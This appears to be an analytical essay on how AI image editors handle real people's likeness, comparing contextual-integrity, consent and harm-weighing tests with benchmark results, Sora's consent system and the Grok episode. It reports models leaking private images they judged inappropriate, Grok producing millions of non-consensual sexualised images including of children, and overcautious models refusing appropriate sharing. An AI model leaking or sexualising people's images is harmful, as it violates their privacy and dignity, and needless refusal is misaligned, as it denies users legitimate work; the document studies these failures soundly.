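The most relevant benchmark is *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a set of paired cases. Each pair starts from a single image and describes one appropriate and one inappropriate way to share it. For instance, a festival photographer may send a picture of someone in traditional dress to a cultural archivist, but not to an employer who is screening job applicants. Because of this pairing, a model can't do well by refusing everything or by judging the image alone. There are 1,026 pairs, each in three forms: a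 list of the theory's parameters, a six-sentence story, and a simulated office task in which the model can send emails and attach files.

Models were good at judging. GPT-5 classified 97% of the bare lists correctly, 94% of the stories and 90% of the office tasks. The models were much worse at acting on those judgements. When Wang and Zhang told them to carry out the tasks, GPT-5 leaked the image or its sensitive content in 57% of the inappropriate cases, and GPT-4o in 90%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B judged 90% of the office tasks correctly but leaked in 92% of the inappropriate ones. In most leaks, the model simply attached the picture.

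A prompt based on contextual integrity, which told the model to check the relevant norms before sharing anything, reduced leaks from 82% to 30% for Mistral-Large-3 and from 80% to 13% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Both models still shared the image in at least 90% of the cases where sharing was appropriate. Asking Mistral to reason step by step reduced its leaks further, to 9%, but it then shared only 13% of the images it should have. This is the best evidence so far that the theory can work as an instruction to a model.

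There are two reasons for caution. First, GPT-4o wrote the stories and helped decide which answers were correct, so a high score partly measures agreement with another model. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's decisions about appropriateness in 92% of a sample of 50 stories, but the reviewers were computer science students, and Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the test doesn't fully capture cultural differences. Second, the stories state who is sending the picture, to whom and on what terms, which is much more than a person supplies by typing "tidy this up for our website".

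Models sometimes leak information that they seem to recognise as private. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) studied four small text models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish appropriate flows of information from inappropriate ones. The probe succeeded almost perfectly on the researchers' own examples and fairly well on an independent set. The models also represented the information type, the recipient and the transmission principle separately. Yet one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays, although only half of the role-plays called for secrecy. When the researchers strengthened the internal signals for the three parameters, leaks fell to 5%.

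These results suggest that small text models encode many privacy norms but fail to apply them, a problem that better training or prompting might fix. With images, the models seem to encode less. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, asked four models where photos had been taken. The right answer might be an exact address for a public landmark but not even the country for a private home. The models gave the level of detail that human annotators considered appropriate in 28% to 47% of cases. Probes of the models' internal activity did better, but still identified the right level in only 54% to 59% of cases.

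Models can also struggle to tell whose privacy is at stake. In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested five small open models on sorting images by privacy risk. Results varied widely, and some models did much worse when the prompt included a list of risk categories. InstructBLIP went from calling nearly every image safe to calling nearly every image private. Llama 3.2, which did best with the categories, found 92% of the images with bystanders in the background, but only a tenth of the images it labelled that way were correct. It often confused the main subject with a bystander, and that distinction makes Request A, the man behind the wedding couple, seem harmless.

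Text models have a related weakness in identifying everyone affected. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent et al., 2026) gave eight models stories about information that concerns several people, such as a group photo. Six of the eight recognised in more than 90% of cases that the information belonged to more than one person, but seven scored below 74% on naming the others affected. For E, a model with this weakness might consider the grandmother and her grandchild but overlook the other relatives. The scores on whether to share are harder to interpret because the correct answer was always no, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly.

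Many of these models were small or are now outdated, and today's best would probably do better. But better models won't help if nobody tests them on context. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark that does cover image editing, tells its judge to consider only what the finished picture depicts, "regardless of intent". A mugshot for Pettifer's birthday party and one for his employer therefore get the same verdict, so a developer could score well without teaching its model to tell them apart.

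### What the photo doesn't show

Even a model with perfect judgement could use only the facts it has. The photo and the instruction contain useful clues, but each leaves out important facts.

| What the provider can observe | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The setting, such as a wedding or an office | The context the photo came from | How the requester got the photo and where the result will go |
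| Apparent age | Whether the person may be a child | The exact age of a teenager or young adult |
| Nudity or clothing | Whether the edit makes the picture more sexual | Whether the person agreed |
| A famous face | Whether the person has a public role | Whether a contract covers this use |
| Wording such as "my grandmother" or "our website" | The requester's relationship and plans | Whether the wording is true |

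The photo doesn't show the requester's relationship to the person in it, whether that person gave permission, or who the intended audience is. These facts matter most in several of the requests, including B, where the verdict on the headshot depended on its audience.

Researchers with time to study each case have the same difficulty. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined 1,526 conversations on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok had made a sexualised picture at a user's request. The user wrote as the person in the picture in 57 of them and referred to somebody else in the other 1,469, so most of the pictures were probably non-consensual. But the researchers could not establish consent in any individual case, because they could not verify who was asking. An abuser can pose as the person in the picture, and a user who refers to somebody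 else may have that person's permission.

Fame is not easy to recognise either. Fontana and colleagues had a Qwen3.5 model sort the people in the pictures into groups such as celebrities, politicians, content creators and private individuals, and it chose the right group only 52% of the time. Human annotators often disagreed too, particularly about who was a content creator and who was a private individual. A woman with 20,000 followers could reasonably count as either. Under a rule that permits more mockery of public figures, a model would have to guess whether many people like her are public figures.

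A product's design can supply some of the missing facts. Grok posts its replies publicly on X, so its maker knows that strangers may see the picture. The maker of a tool that places edited headshots directly on a company's staff page would also know the audience. If an app returns a file to the user's phone, its maker doesn't know who will see the picture.

### Asking the requester

Before making the mugshot, the model could ask whether Pettifer knows about it and who will see it. Answering takes the requester a few seconds and may settle the matter in an honest case, but a dishonest requester can give the same answers.

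Yan Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, tested how AI systems handle such a claim. Ren gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi a photo of Ren's own face and a request from a fictional company. In one version, the company had no licence to use the photo but said that the woman in it had agreed verbally. Some runs included a rule that only a valid authorisation from the depicted person was enough. With this rule, none of the systems accepted the company's word. Without it, they wrote the requested advertising brief and caption in 5 of 15 runs. The experiment involved one person's face and no image editing, so we can't infer from it how often image models would make the same mistake. But it shows that a system's response can depend heavily on whether the provider has stated a rule.

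When the rule was in force and permission was missing or unverified, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 runs, while Kimi did so in 5 and otherwise blocked the request. Asking is more useful to an honest company, which can then get permission. Still, the rule that Ren used would be too strict for many ordinary edits. The couple in A would have to admit that the stranger never agreed, and the grandchild in E could never get the grandmother's permission. Both would be refused if they told the truth, but might get the edit if they falsely claimed to have permission.

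An answer is evidence only if honest people give it more often than dishonest people. Nearly everyone who wants the mugshot will say Pettifer is in on the joke, so the provider learns almost nothing from that answer. Answers that count against the requester are more informative, because few people lie to be refused. If someone says the mugshot is for Pettifer's employer, the model should believe it and decline.

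How far a provider trusts a favourable answer should also depend on what happens if it is false. If the manager in B lies about the website, some friends see a tidied portrait that the employee never meant for them. If the requester in C lies about having the woman's permission, an acquaintance gets a picture of her half-dressed and can send it to anyone. A provider could reasonably accept the manager's word but not that of the requester in C.

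## Asking whether the depicted person agreed: the consent test

A provider could skip most questions about settings, audiences and purposes and ask only whether the depicted person agreed to the edit. Many people already think about their likeness this way. An actor in a report by MPR News (2025) objected to having an image "out there" without giving permission or "having control over the performance", and both objections would apply even if the picture did no harm.

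### Wrongs without harm

*Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026), an Oxford philosophy paper, defends this view in detail. It starts from a case devised by Carl Öhman. A woman posts ordinary photos of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. The technology guarantees that nobody else, including her, will ever learn the deepfake exists, so she suffers no distress and her reputation and career are safe. Öhman expects most people to think the man has still done something wrong.

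Other acts also seem to be wrong without causing harm. A trespasser who crosses your land and leaves no trace has wronged you, and so has someone who secretly photographs you after promising not to. Philosophers call these bare wrongings. Kirkpatrick follows David Owens in explaining them through authority. People have an interest in deciding what others may do with their property, apart from any interest in how things turn out, and the trespasser takes that decision away from the owner.

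Kirkpatrick then extends this authority to likeness. People act in public through their faces and voices, so they have an interest in being the only source of the actions that appear under their identity. A deepfake makes a person's likeness do something the person never chose. Kirkpatrick calls this "algorithmic conscription" and holds that it wrongs the person even if the file stays private.

Kirkpatrick argues that falsehood isn't what makes deepfakes wrong. He imagines a pornographic actor who has already released a real scene. Someone then recreates it frame by frame with a body double and adds the actor's face. The copy reveals nothing new about the actor, who still seems to have a complaint. Kirkpatrick compares the maker to a creditor who steals a debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly the £50 he is owed. The amount is correct, but the debtor should have been the one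 to sign. A watermark doesn't solve the problem either, because disclosing that the scene is fake doesn't give the maker permission to create it.

If an edit is wrong because the depicted person didn't agree to it, their permission can remove that wrong, even when the result is unflattering. The influencer and boxer Jake Paul let people use his likeness in OpenAI's video app Sora, and one video showed the police confronting him over a fake hit-and-run. Request F, the mugshot of Alan Pettifer, has similar content, but as far as the provider knows, nobody asked him for permission.

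The argument relies on a shared reaction to the secret deepfake. Kirkpatrick concedes an "intuition stalemate" with people who see it as an extension of private fantasy, and claims only to explain the wrong to those who already feel it. The choice of cases is also a problem because both main deepfake examples are pornographic. Öhman thinks the wrong comes partly from pornography's role in the oppression of women. Kirkpatrick answers that a rich, powerful man would be wronged too, which suggests that gender isn't the whole explanation but doesn't rule out the sexual content as part of it. If somebody privately edited a winter coat onto a colleague's photo, few people would feel that the colleague had been robbed of anything, so authority over likeness may be real but count for little in most edits.

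Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, reached a similar position after people used the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photos. Madung argues for a "right not to be generated" because, on this view, the injury occurs when the system processes the likeness, and distribution multiplies it. Under this right, image systems would keep edits of real people off by default. But Madung directs the right at sexual, fraudulent and impersonating uses and says it would not ban all synthetic media. That narrower version is easier to accept, although it forbids uses largely because of the harm they do.

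### Depiction and simulation

People often use each other's images without permission. They take a stranger's photo to the hairdresser, paint celebrities from photographs and draw rude cartoons of politicians. Kirkpatrick permits all of these as depiction, in which an artist uses their own skill to interpret the subject. In simulation, by contrast, software uses the subject's face as material for something presented as the subject's own performance. Private sexual fantasy is also permissible, because it leaves no artefact outside the mind.

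This distinction combines how a picture was made with what it appears to show, and the two don't always go together in photo editing. If a skilled retoucher painted the swimwear picture in Request C by hand, the woman would have much the same complaint. An image model can also turn a photo of a politician into a crude cartoon that nobody would mistake for a record of something he did. Everything that providers' models make is algorithmic, so providers can't sort requests by how the picture is made. They would have to go by whether the result looks like a record of something the person did.

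Even that version counts against Request D. Kirkpatrick protects satire in the form of a crude drawing, but a realistic photo of a head of government in a clown costume looks like a simulation, and the politician hasn't agreed to it. One could reply that the value of political mockery outweighs the wrong done to him, but then a provider needs to know more than whether he consented.

### What each form of consent requires

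"Consent" covers several arrangements, which ask very different things of a provider.

| Form | What it means | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Express | The person says yes to the use | A record of the answer, and proof that it came from the person in the photo |
| Implied | The person's conduct or the setting indicates agreement | Knowledge of the setting and of what people in it expect |
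| Opt-in | Nobody may use the likeness until the person agrees | A way to enrol, and a block on edits of everyone else |
| Opt-out | Others may use the likeness until the person objects | A way to notify people, and a way to recognise objectors in later uploads |
| Revocable | The person can withdraw permission | A record of the pictures made under it, and the power to delete them |
| Limited by purpose | Permission covers some uses and not others | Controls on content, users and audience |

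A provider can combine these, and its choice of default matters a great deal. When OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT in spring 2025, public figures could reportedly opt out of having their likeness generated. UTS (2025), an Australian university, observed that the country's politicians had either chosen not to opt out or not heard of the option. OpenAI could therefore infer almost nothing about what they wanted from their silence. Opt-out also requires the provider to recognise the people who object, so a schoolteacher who wants to block edits of her photos might have to give the company a scan of her face.

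Consent can be implied without a formal agreement, but it is easy to read too much into people's behaviour. A public account, for example, is poor evidence that its owner has agreed to edits. In the podcast discussion *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles says people may not expect others to be able to modify what they post, and that some have been asked to make their accounts public for immigration or border checks.

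### How Sora 2 obtained and limited consent

OpenAI built an unusually thorough consent system for Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound. It launched the model on 30 September 2025 with a social app that let users put themselves and their friends into invented scenes. The company first called this feature "cameos" and later "characters".

To enrol, a person made a short video and audio recording in the app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the recording verified the person's identity and captured their likeness. A saved photo of somebody else was therefore not supposed to be enough to enrol them. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) also describes a block on videos of real people who had not enrolled. OpenAI restricted uploads of photos of realistic people, and did not support generating videos of public figures from text prompts.

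Enrolled people could choose whether only they, people they approved, mutual followers, or everyone could use their likeness, according to OpenAI's *Characters*. They could withdraw access at any time. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) explains that they could also see and delete any video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that the app notified people when somebody used their likeness. These controls were meant to stop anyone from using Sora to make the secret deepfake that Kirkpatrick worries about.

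At first, people had less control over what their likeness could be used for. At launch, OpenAI's example of a preference was that a person's character should always wear a fedora. The Decoder reported that, after criticism of abusive deepfakes, OpenAI let people keep their likeness out of political videos or ban particular words. It also offered a "strict mode", which limited changes to a person's appearance, avoided embarrassing scenes and kept traits such as religion and gender presentation broadly consistent. People who had agreed to appear in friends' videos had evidently not agreed to every use that friends or strangers might make of their likeness.

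The system failed in two ways. First, OpenAI did not enforce its policy requiring performers to opt in, and users generated the likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston during the invitation-only launch. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that OpenAI apologised, according to the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, and promised to strengthen its safeguards with the union and the talent agencies. Two large agencies had already opted their clients out, which would have been unnecessary if the opt-in system had worked.

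The second failure concerned the dead, who cannot enrol. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter Bernice King called demeaning, and in October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of him. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reports a joint statement in which the company and the King estate recognised a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Representatives of an estate could ask OpenAI to stop, so the families of historical figures had to opt out, whereas living people had to opt in. The statement did not make clear who counted as a historical figure rather than a public one.

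In March 2026 OpenAI relaxed the system for ordinary people. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that users could now upload photos of family and friends and turn them into videos, after attesting that everyone shown had consented. This made the product useful to people whose relatives would never install an app, but it replaced a check on the depicted person with a statement by the requester. OpenAI partly compensated by limiting content more tightly than it did for enrolled characters and by watermarking every shared video.

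OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developer access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company cited focus and growing demand for computing power, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, so the closure is little evidence about whether consent by enrolment works. The model may return. The Information reported in October that OpenAI was negotiating with a film-technology start-up that would adapt and sell it. The start-up's founders include Sora's former head, Bill Peebles, according to a summary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). Anyone who thinks consent covers only the purpose it was given for would expect the new company to ask people again, because they agreed to appear in a social app, not in a film studio's tools.

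### The stranger at the wedding

If a provider requires express consent for every edit, the couple in Request A cannot have the stranger removed from their wedding photo, because they have no way to ask that person. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users that they could not edit images depicting "any real individual without their explicit consent". Read literally, that rule forbids the removal and also forbids the couple from brightening a group photo until every guest in it has consented.

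The authority argument doesn't support such a broad rule. It applies when someone's likeness is made to perform acts they never chose, but the man is no longer in the edited photo. If he cares about controlling his image, he has more reason to object to the original, which shows his face to everyone the couple send it to. OpenAI's general usage policy fits this case better. It bars the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and the finished wedding photo contains no likeness of the man.

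A sensible consent rule would therefore cover edits that add a recognisable person or change how one appears, but not edits that remove one. It would permit A, but it would also permit someone to erase a witness from a photo of an accident, which mainly wrongs the people the picture misleads. A provider needs another reason to refuse that edit, because it would be unacceptable even if the witness consented.

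### Consent on behalf of children and the dead

Young children can't give meaningful consent to an edit, so their parents usually decide for them, as they do for school portraits. But a parent's permission should carry less weight than an adult's permission for themselves. Jake Paul may agree to look ridiculous because he is risking his own reputation, whereas a parent is risking the child's and should decide in the child's interest. A parent may therefore approve a birthday card of a toddler riding a dragon, but not a realistic video that humiliates the toddler to amuse the parent's followers. As children grow, their own refusals should count for more, and once they are adults they should be able to withdraw consent a parent gave.

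Providers also have trouble telling whether the person uploading a child's photo is a parent, since teachers, aunts and strangers can upload one too. OpenAI's Sora protected children mainly through stricter content rules for any upload that seemed to show a minor, whoever supplied it. The parental controls OpenAI described covered things like messages and the feed. Stricter content rules are reasonable when the child can't object and the provider can't verify the adult, although they give an honest parent no extra latitude.

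In Request E, the grandmother can't consent to a restored portrait or to an animated smile. If express consent were always necessary, nobody could repair a photo of a dead relative, which seems absurd. Implied consent covers the restoration fairly well, because people who sit for a family portrait generally expect the family to keep it, and repairing the creases is part of keeping it. The smile is harder to cover, because few people who sat for portraits decades ago could have imagined an animated one.

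Kirkpatrick accepts films that "revive" dead actors if the makers have the relevant permissions, but doesn't say who can grant them. The authority argument makes this difficult. An executor can sign cheques for an estate because money passes to other people. But if the grandmother's interest was in being the sole author of her own actions, that interest doesn't pass to her descendants, and they can't agree to an added smile on her behalf. There are good reasons to consult relatives, who can report what she would have wanted and whose own feelings matter too, but their answers don't amount to her consent.

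It is also unclear which relatives to consult. If one grandchild's permission is enough, the others have no say, but if every descendant must agree, a single cousin can stop the rest from having a keepsake. A workable compromise would be to let any close relative restore the portrait or animate it for private viewing, but to expect wider family agreement before anyone publishes the animation. Any explicit wishes the grandmother left should override what her relatives want. The provider will usually know only what the grandchild says about her wishes or the family's.

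OpenAI avoids the problem of unanimity for historical figures by waiting for an objection, which favours families with lawyers and a famous name. Scripps News reported that OpenAI cracked down on videos of King, Michael Jackson and Mister Rogers only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. An ordinary family may never learn that a video of their grandmother exists. If they don't, an opt-out system won't protect her, whatever rights the law gives to estates.

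### Verification, satire and the uninformed click

The most practical objection to the consent test is that providers can't check consent at scale. Redmiles divides the task into recognising that a picture shows a particular person and finding out whether that person agreed. Neither is solved. Developers built face recognition to match real photographs with near certainty at places such as borders, but Redmiles says there has been almost no research on how well it identifies people in generated images. There is also no objective test of resemblance, so it is unclear whose judgment the software should imitate. A company could attach a cryptographic record of consent to an image, but the record helps only if the platforms that later host the image preserve and respect it.

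Sora's approach is a partial answer. A provider can verify people who enrol and refuse to depict anyone else, so it doesn't need to identify the rest. But it must then refuse many harmless edits, including edits to most family photos. OpenAI evidently found this too restrictive, because within six months it moved to attestation, in which users state that they have consent. Users can still lie, but they have to do so explicitly, which gives the provider a clear ground for closing their accounts. Claims that consent is missing can also be false. Redmiles describes campaigns in which activists reported sex workers' content en masse to get it taken down.

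A second objection is that people with something to hide would refuse consent. No head of government is likely to approve the clown costume in D, and a newspaper that needed permission to brighten a photo of a politician meeting a criminal would never get it. Defenders of consent can exempt satire and reporting about public figures, as long as the picture doesn't pass for a genuine record. Renée DiResta, who hosts the podcast, asks where debates about the free speech of users and AI companies leave the person depicted. Bernice King wrote that many of the videos of her father "never rose to the level of free speech". These are good reasons to keep the exemption narrow, but a provider that grants any exemption accepts that some edits are permissible against the depicted person's wishes.

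Consent may also be uninformed or given under pressure. A Sora user who selected "everyone" couldn't foresee what millions of strangers would request, and the employee in B may agree to a retouched headshot because the manager is standing there. Better notices help only a little, because they can't describe videos that nobody has thought of yet. Continuing control helps more. Sora's users could inspect drafts, delete videos and change their original choice once they saw its results. OpenAI also prevented people from downloading drafts that contained somebody's character. But deleting a published video doesn't erase screen recordings of it, and none of these controls help the employee, who may be just as afraid to withdraw consent as to refuse it.

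### Consent as one condition among several

In contextual integrity, consent is one of several transmission principles, so an evaluator who knows that a person consented still has to ask who receives the picture, what it shows and whether the arrangement suits the setting.

The two tests become more alike as consent becomes more specific. Sora's settings for who could use a likeness, what that likeness could do and whether drafts could leave the app covered much of what Nissenbaum's parameters describe. A person who agrees that "my team may use this headshot, lightly retouched, on the staff page" has stated a norm for one flow of information. A simple yes leaves most of those details open, so a provider relying on it has to infer them from what people in that setting normally expect.

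The two tests give different results when an ordinary edit lacks consent or when the consent is suspect. Contextual integrity can permit the wedding edit in A because people routinely tidy such photos and the stranger loses nothing. It can also rule out editing the headshot in B, even though the employee said yes, if managers are using their power over staff to extract agreement. The consent test can account for the second case only if it also requires consent to be free, and judging whether it was free means looking at the relationship between the two people.

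The consent test works better than contextual integrity when somebody makes a picture and shows it to no one. Kirkpatrick argues that accounts based on controlling information don't capture this wrong. Nissenbaum's five parameters have the same gap, which a sixth parameter for use would fill. Even then, contextual integrity would condemn the private swimwear picture in C only because it breaks a norm about how acquaintances treat each other's photos. On the authority view, the woman could object even if her society had no such norm or allowed men to make these pictures freely.

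## Weighing harm against benefit

Under the consent test, the woman in Request C has a complaint even if the swimwear picture never harms her. The harm test weighs only the damage an edit would do against its benefit. Kirkpatrick thinks this approach is incomplete but describes it as a common view, on which a deepfake is wrong when it causes or constitutes harm to someone. The test suits providers because it allows many edits without anyone's permission. For example, the couple in Request A don't have to find the stranger at their wedding, since removing him from the photo hurts no one.

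### How the calculation works

A provider applying the test lists the ways an edit could hurt people, then estimates how likely and how serious each one is. If the first harm has probability *p*₁ and severity *s*₁, the second *p*₂ and *s*₂, and so on, the expected harm is:

*H* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

The provider also estimates the benefit, *B*, and refuses if *H* is greater than *tB*, where *t* is a threshold. Setting *t* at 1 gives harm and benefit equal weight. A more cautious provider might set it at 0.1 and carry out an edit only if the benefit is at least ten times the expected harm.

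Humiliation has no unit of measurement, so the formula can only help to organise a judgement. It still explains some verdicts that the consent test can't. For example, erasing a witness from a photo of an accident is wrong because an injured person could lose compensation as a result.

The probabilities apply to groups of requests. Many people may send a provider the same instruction with similar photos, and if the provider can't tell the requests apart, it has to give them all the same answer. *p* is the share of those requests that would lead to harm.

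Some harms are so serious that no benefit can offset them. A provider should refuse to make sexual images of children, whatever reason the requester gives.

### Seven kinds of harm

A provider can base its initial list of harms on the taxonomy that Bariach and colleagues drew from earlier research, mostly on deepfakes.

| Category | What happens | When the harm arises |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | The picture damages the person's standing, and sometimes their income | On release |
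| Sexual | The picture uses the person's likeness for somebody's gratification or to harass them | On making and on release |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | The picture sexualises a child | On making and on release |
| Security | Someone uses the picture for blackmail, fraud or bullying | On release |
| Representational | The model distorts the person's culture or identity | On making |
| Misinformation and truth degradation | Viewers believe something false, or stop trusting real pictures | On release |
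| Illocutionary | The person has to deny the picture or fight to have it removed | Mostly on release |

"Illocutionary" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes what people do by speaking. A fake does illocutionary harm by forcing someone to speak when they would rather not. Bariach and colleagues extend the idea to people who stop posting photos because they know what AI can do with those photos.

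The taxonomy sorts harms by their nature rather than by the method that causes them. Impersonation isn't a category, for example, because an impersonator might damage a reputation, commit fraud or both. This helps identify the harms in Request F, the mugshot. Alan Pettifer could suffer reputational harm, his employer could believe something false, and he would have to convince people that the police never arrested him. But one picture can fall into several categories, so a provider that adds up the harms may count the same injury twice. The taxonomy also doesn't include probabilities or severities, so a provider has to find those elsewhere.

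### The Grok episode

The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit that Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Anyone could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo, and the account would post the result on X.

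In late December, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok had posted about 312,000 images in the previous nine days, and its total for the next nine passed 4.4 million. One woman who found a sexualised picture of herself told Grok to "immediately delete this".

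X first limited image requests to paying subscribers, a change Conger and colleagues date to 8 January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that lawmakers and victims called this "insulting" and "not effective". On 14 January X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that the block wasn't yet working. The block also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

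Several groups tried to measure how many sexualized images Grok was generating. Indicator, a news site, reported an early count by the AI-detection company Copyleaks. The non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the Grok account for a day, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Conger and colleagues published the New York Times' estimate beside one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

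| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it observed | About 1 a minute |
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million, or 41% of images |
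| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million, or 65% of images |

The last three estimates are closer than they look. The newspaper's figure averages about 8,300 images an hour over its period, and CCDH's averages about 11,400. CCDH's broad definition included any realistic picture of a person in swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH also ignored the prompts, so its total mixes edits of real photos with pictures made from text alone. None of the three largest estimates shows how many people had agreed to the pictures.

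CCDH's figure for children is also an estimate. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH extrapolated that number from 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even 19,000 would be appalling. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, so the harm continued after the company had changed its rules.

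Governments opened investigations, including the Canadian one that found a breach of privacy law. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies. Virginia's attorney general called the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool.

### Abuse after the restrictions

X's restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. X had declined to give them data, so they collected the posts through ten accounts of their own. Grok produced an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the team could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

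A Qwen3.5 model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to request a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. One researcher checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown, the share is 2.94%. The real share could be higher, because the team checked only 100 of the unflagged conversations. If 1% of all unflagged conversations were missed cases, the share would be about 4%.

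CCDH's figure of 65% of images in January isn't comparable with Fontana and colleagues' figure of 3% in March, because CCDH counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. They did find cases throughout the five weeks, and the share was above 6% on the worst day.

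Nearly 86% of the confirmed conversations targeted a single person, and 81% of the people targeted looked feminine. Content creators made up 25% of targets, celebrities 24%, private individuals 23% and politicians 5%. These shares are rough because the model often confused creators with private individuals, but they suggest that protecting only famous people would leave out many victims.

A small group of users committed much of the abuse. Of about 20,000 people who asked Grok for images, 839 obtained at least one of the sexualised pictures. The 170 who did so repeatedly accounted for 56% of cases, and nine users accounted for 20%. Suspending repeat offenders would therefore prevent many cases, though the other 669 users appeared in the data only once.

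### Small edits and instant publication

Most of the abusive requests in the Delft study were for changes to an existing picture. About 60% of conversations involved making clothes more revealing, 54% a sexualised outfit, and 42% removing clothes or exposing more skin. A fifth involved a new pose or camera angle. Three quarters combined at least two kinds of change. Many of these instructions would be unremarkable in a fashion studio, but they become harmful because of who is in the photo and the combined effect of the changes.

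A provider that scores each edit separately can miss harm that builds up over several edits. Suppose it refuses any edit that adds more than 10 units of expected harm. Five edits that add 3 units each will all pass, but together they add 15. The provider should therefore compare each result with the first photo in the conversation, not with the previous version. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend that safety tests follow whole sequences of edits. Comparing with the first photo still fails if the earlier edits were made elsewhere and the provider sees only the last one.

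Grok also removed the gap between making a picture and publishing it. Fontana and colleagues explain that an abuser previously had to find a suitable tool, obtain photos of the target, make the picture in private and then post it elsewhere. On X, one reply did all of this. A provider that returns a file to the requester has to estimate how likely the picture is to be released, but on X release was almost certain. Bariach and colleagues suggest that developers should prevent the harms of making a picture, while social platforms could deal with those that come from spreading it, but this division offers little protection when one company both develops the model and runs the platform.

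The episode also weakens the argument that refusing is pointless because abusers can use other tools. During the 24 hours Oh studied, the five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Such tools had existed for years, but far more people used one when it was easy, public and promoted by the platform's owner.

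### The swimwear edit and the mugshot

The provider has to estimate the risk in C from the details of the request, because the Delft study doesn't show what share of swimwear requests are abusive. Its 5% figure is the share of abusive conversations that featured swimwear.

The requester has taken an acquaintance's photo from her public page. He might want the edited picture for sexual pleasure, to mock her or to send to other people, and she could suffer harassment or lose standing with her family or employer. The benefit is small, because an invented person would serve as well if he only wants a picture of someone in swimwear. Any further benefit he gets from using her photo is hard to separate from the intrusion on her. If she wants to see how she would look, she can upload the photo herself. Under the test, the AI should therefore refuse the request.

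If the provider knows only the photo and the text of the request, the likely requesters also include shops and women editing their own pictures, so the benefit is larger. The harm still seems serious enough to justify refusal unless the provider has some evidence of who is asking, as it would in an app built for clothing retailers.

In F, the answer depends on what share of the people who ask for such a mugshot mean to hurt someone. Suppose a mugshot used as a party prop gives 1 unit of benefit and one sent to an employer does 99 units of harm. Then one malicious requester in a hundred cancels out the benefit from the other ninety-nine. These numbers are invented, but when the possible harm is so much larger than the benefit, even a small share of malicious requests can justify refusing every request.

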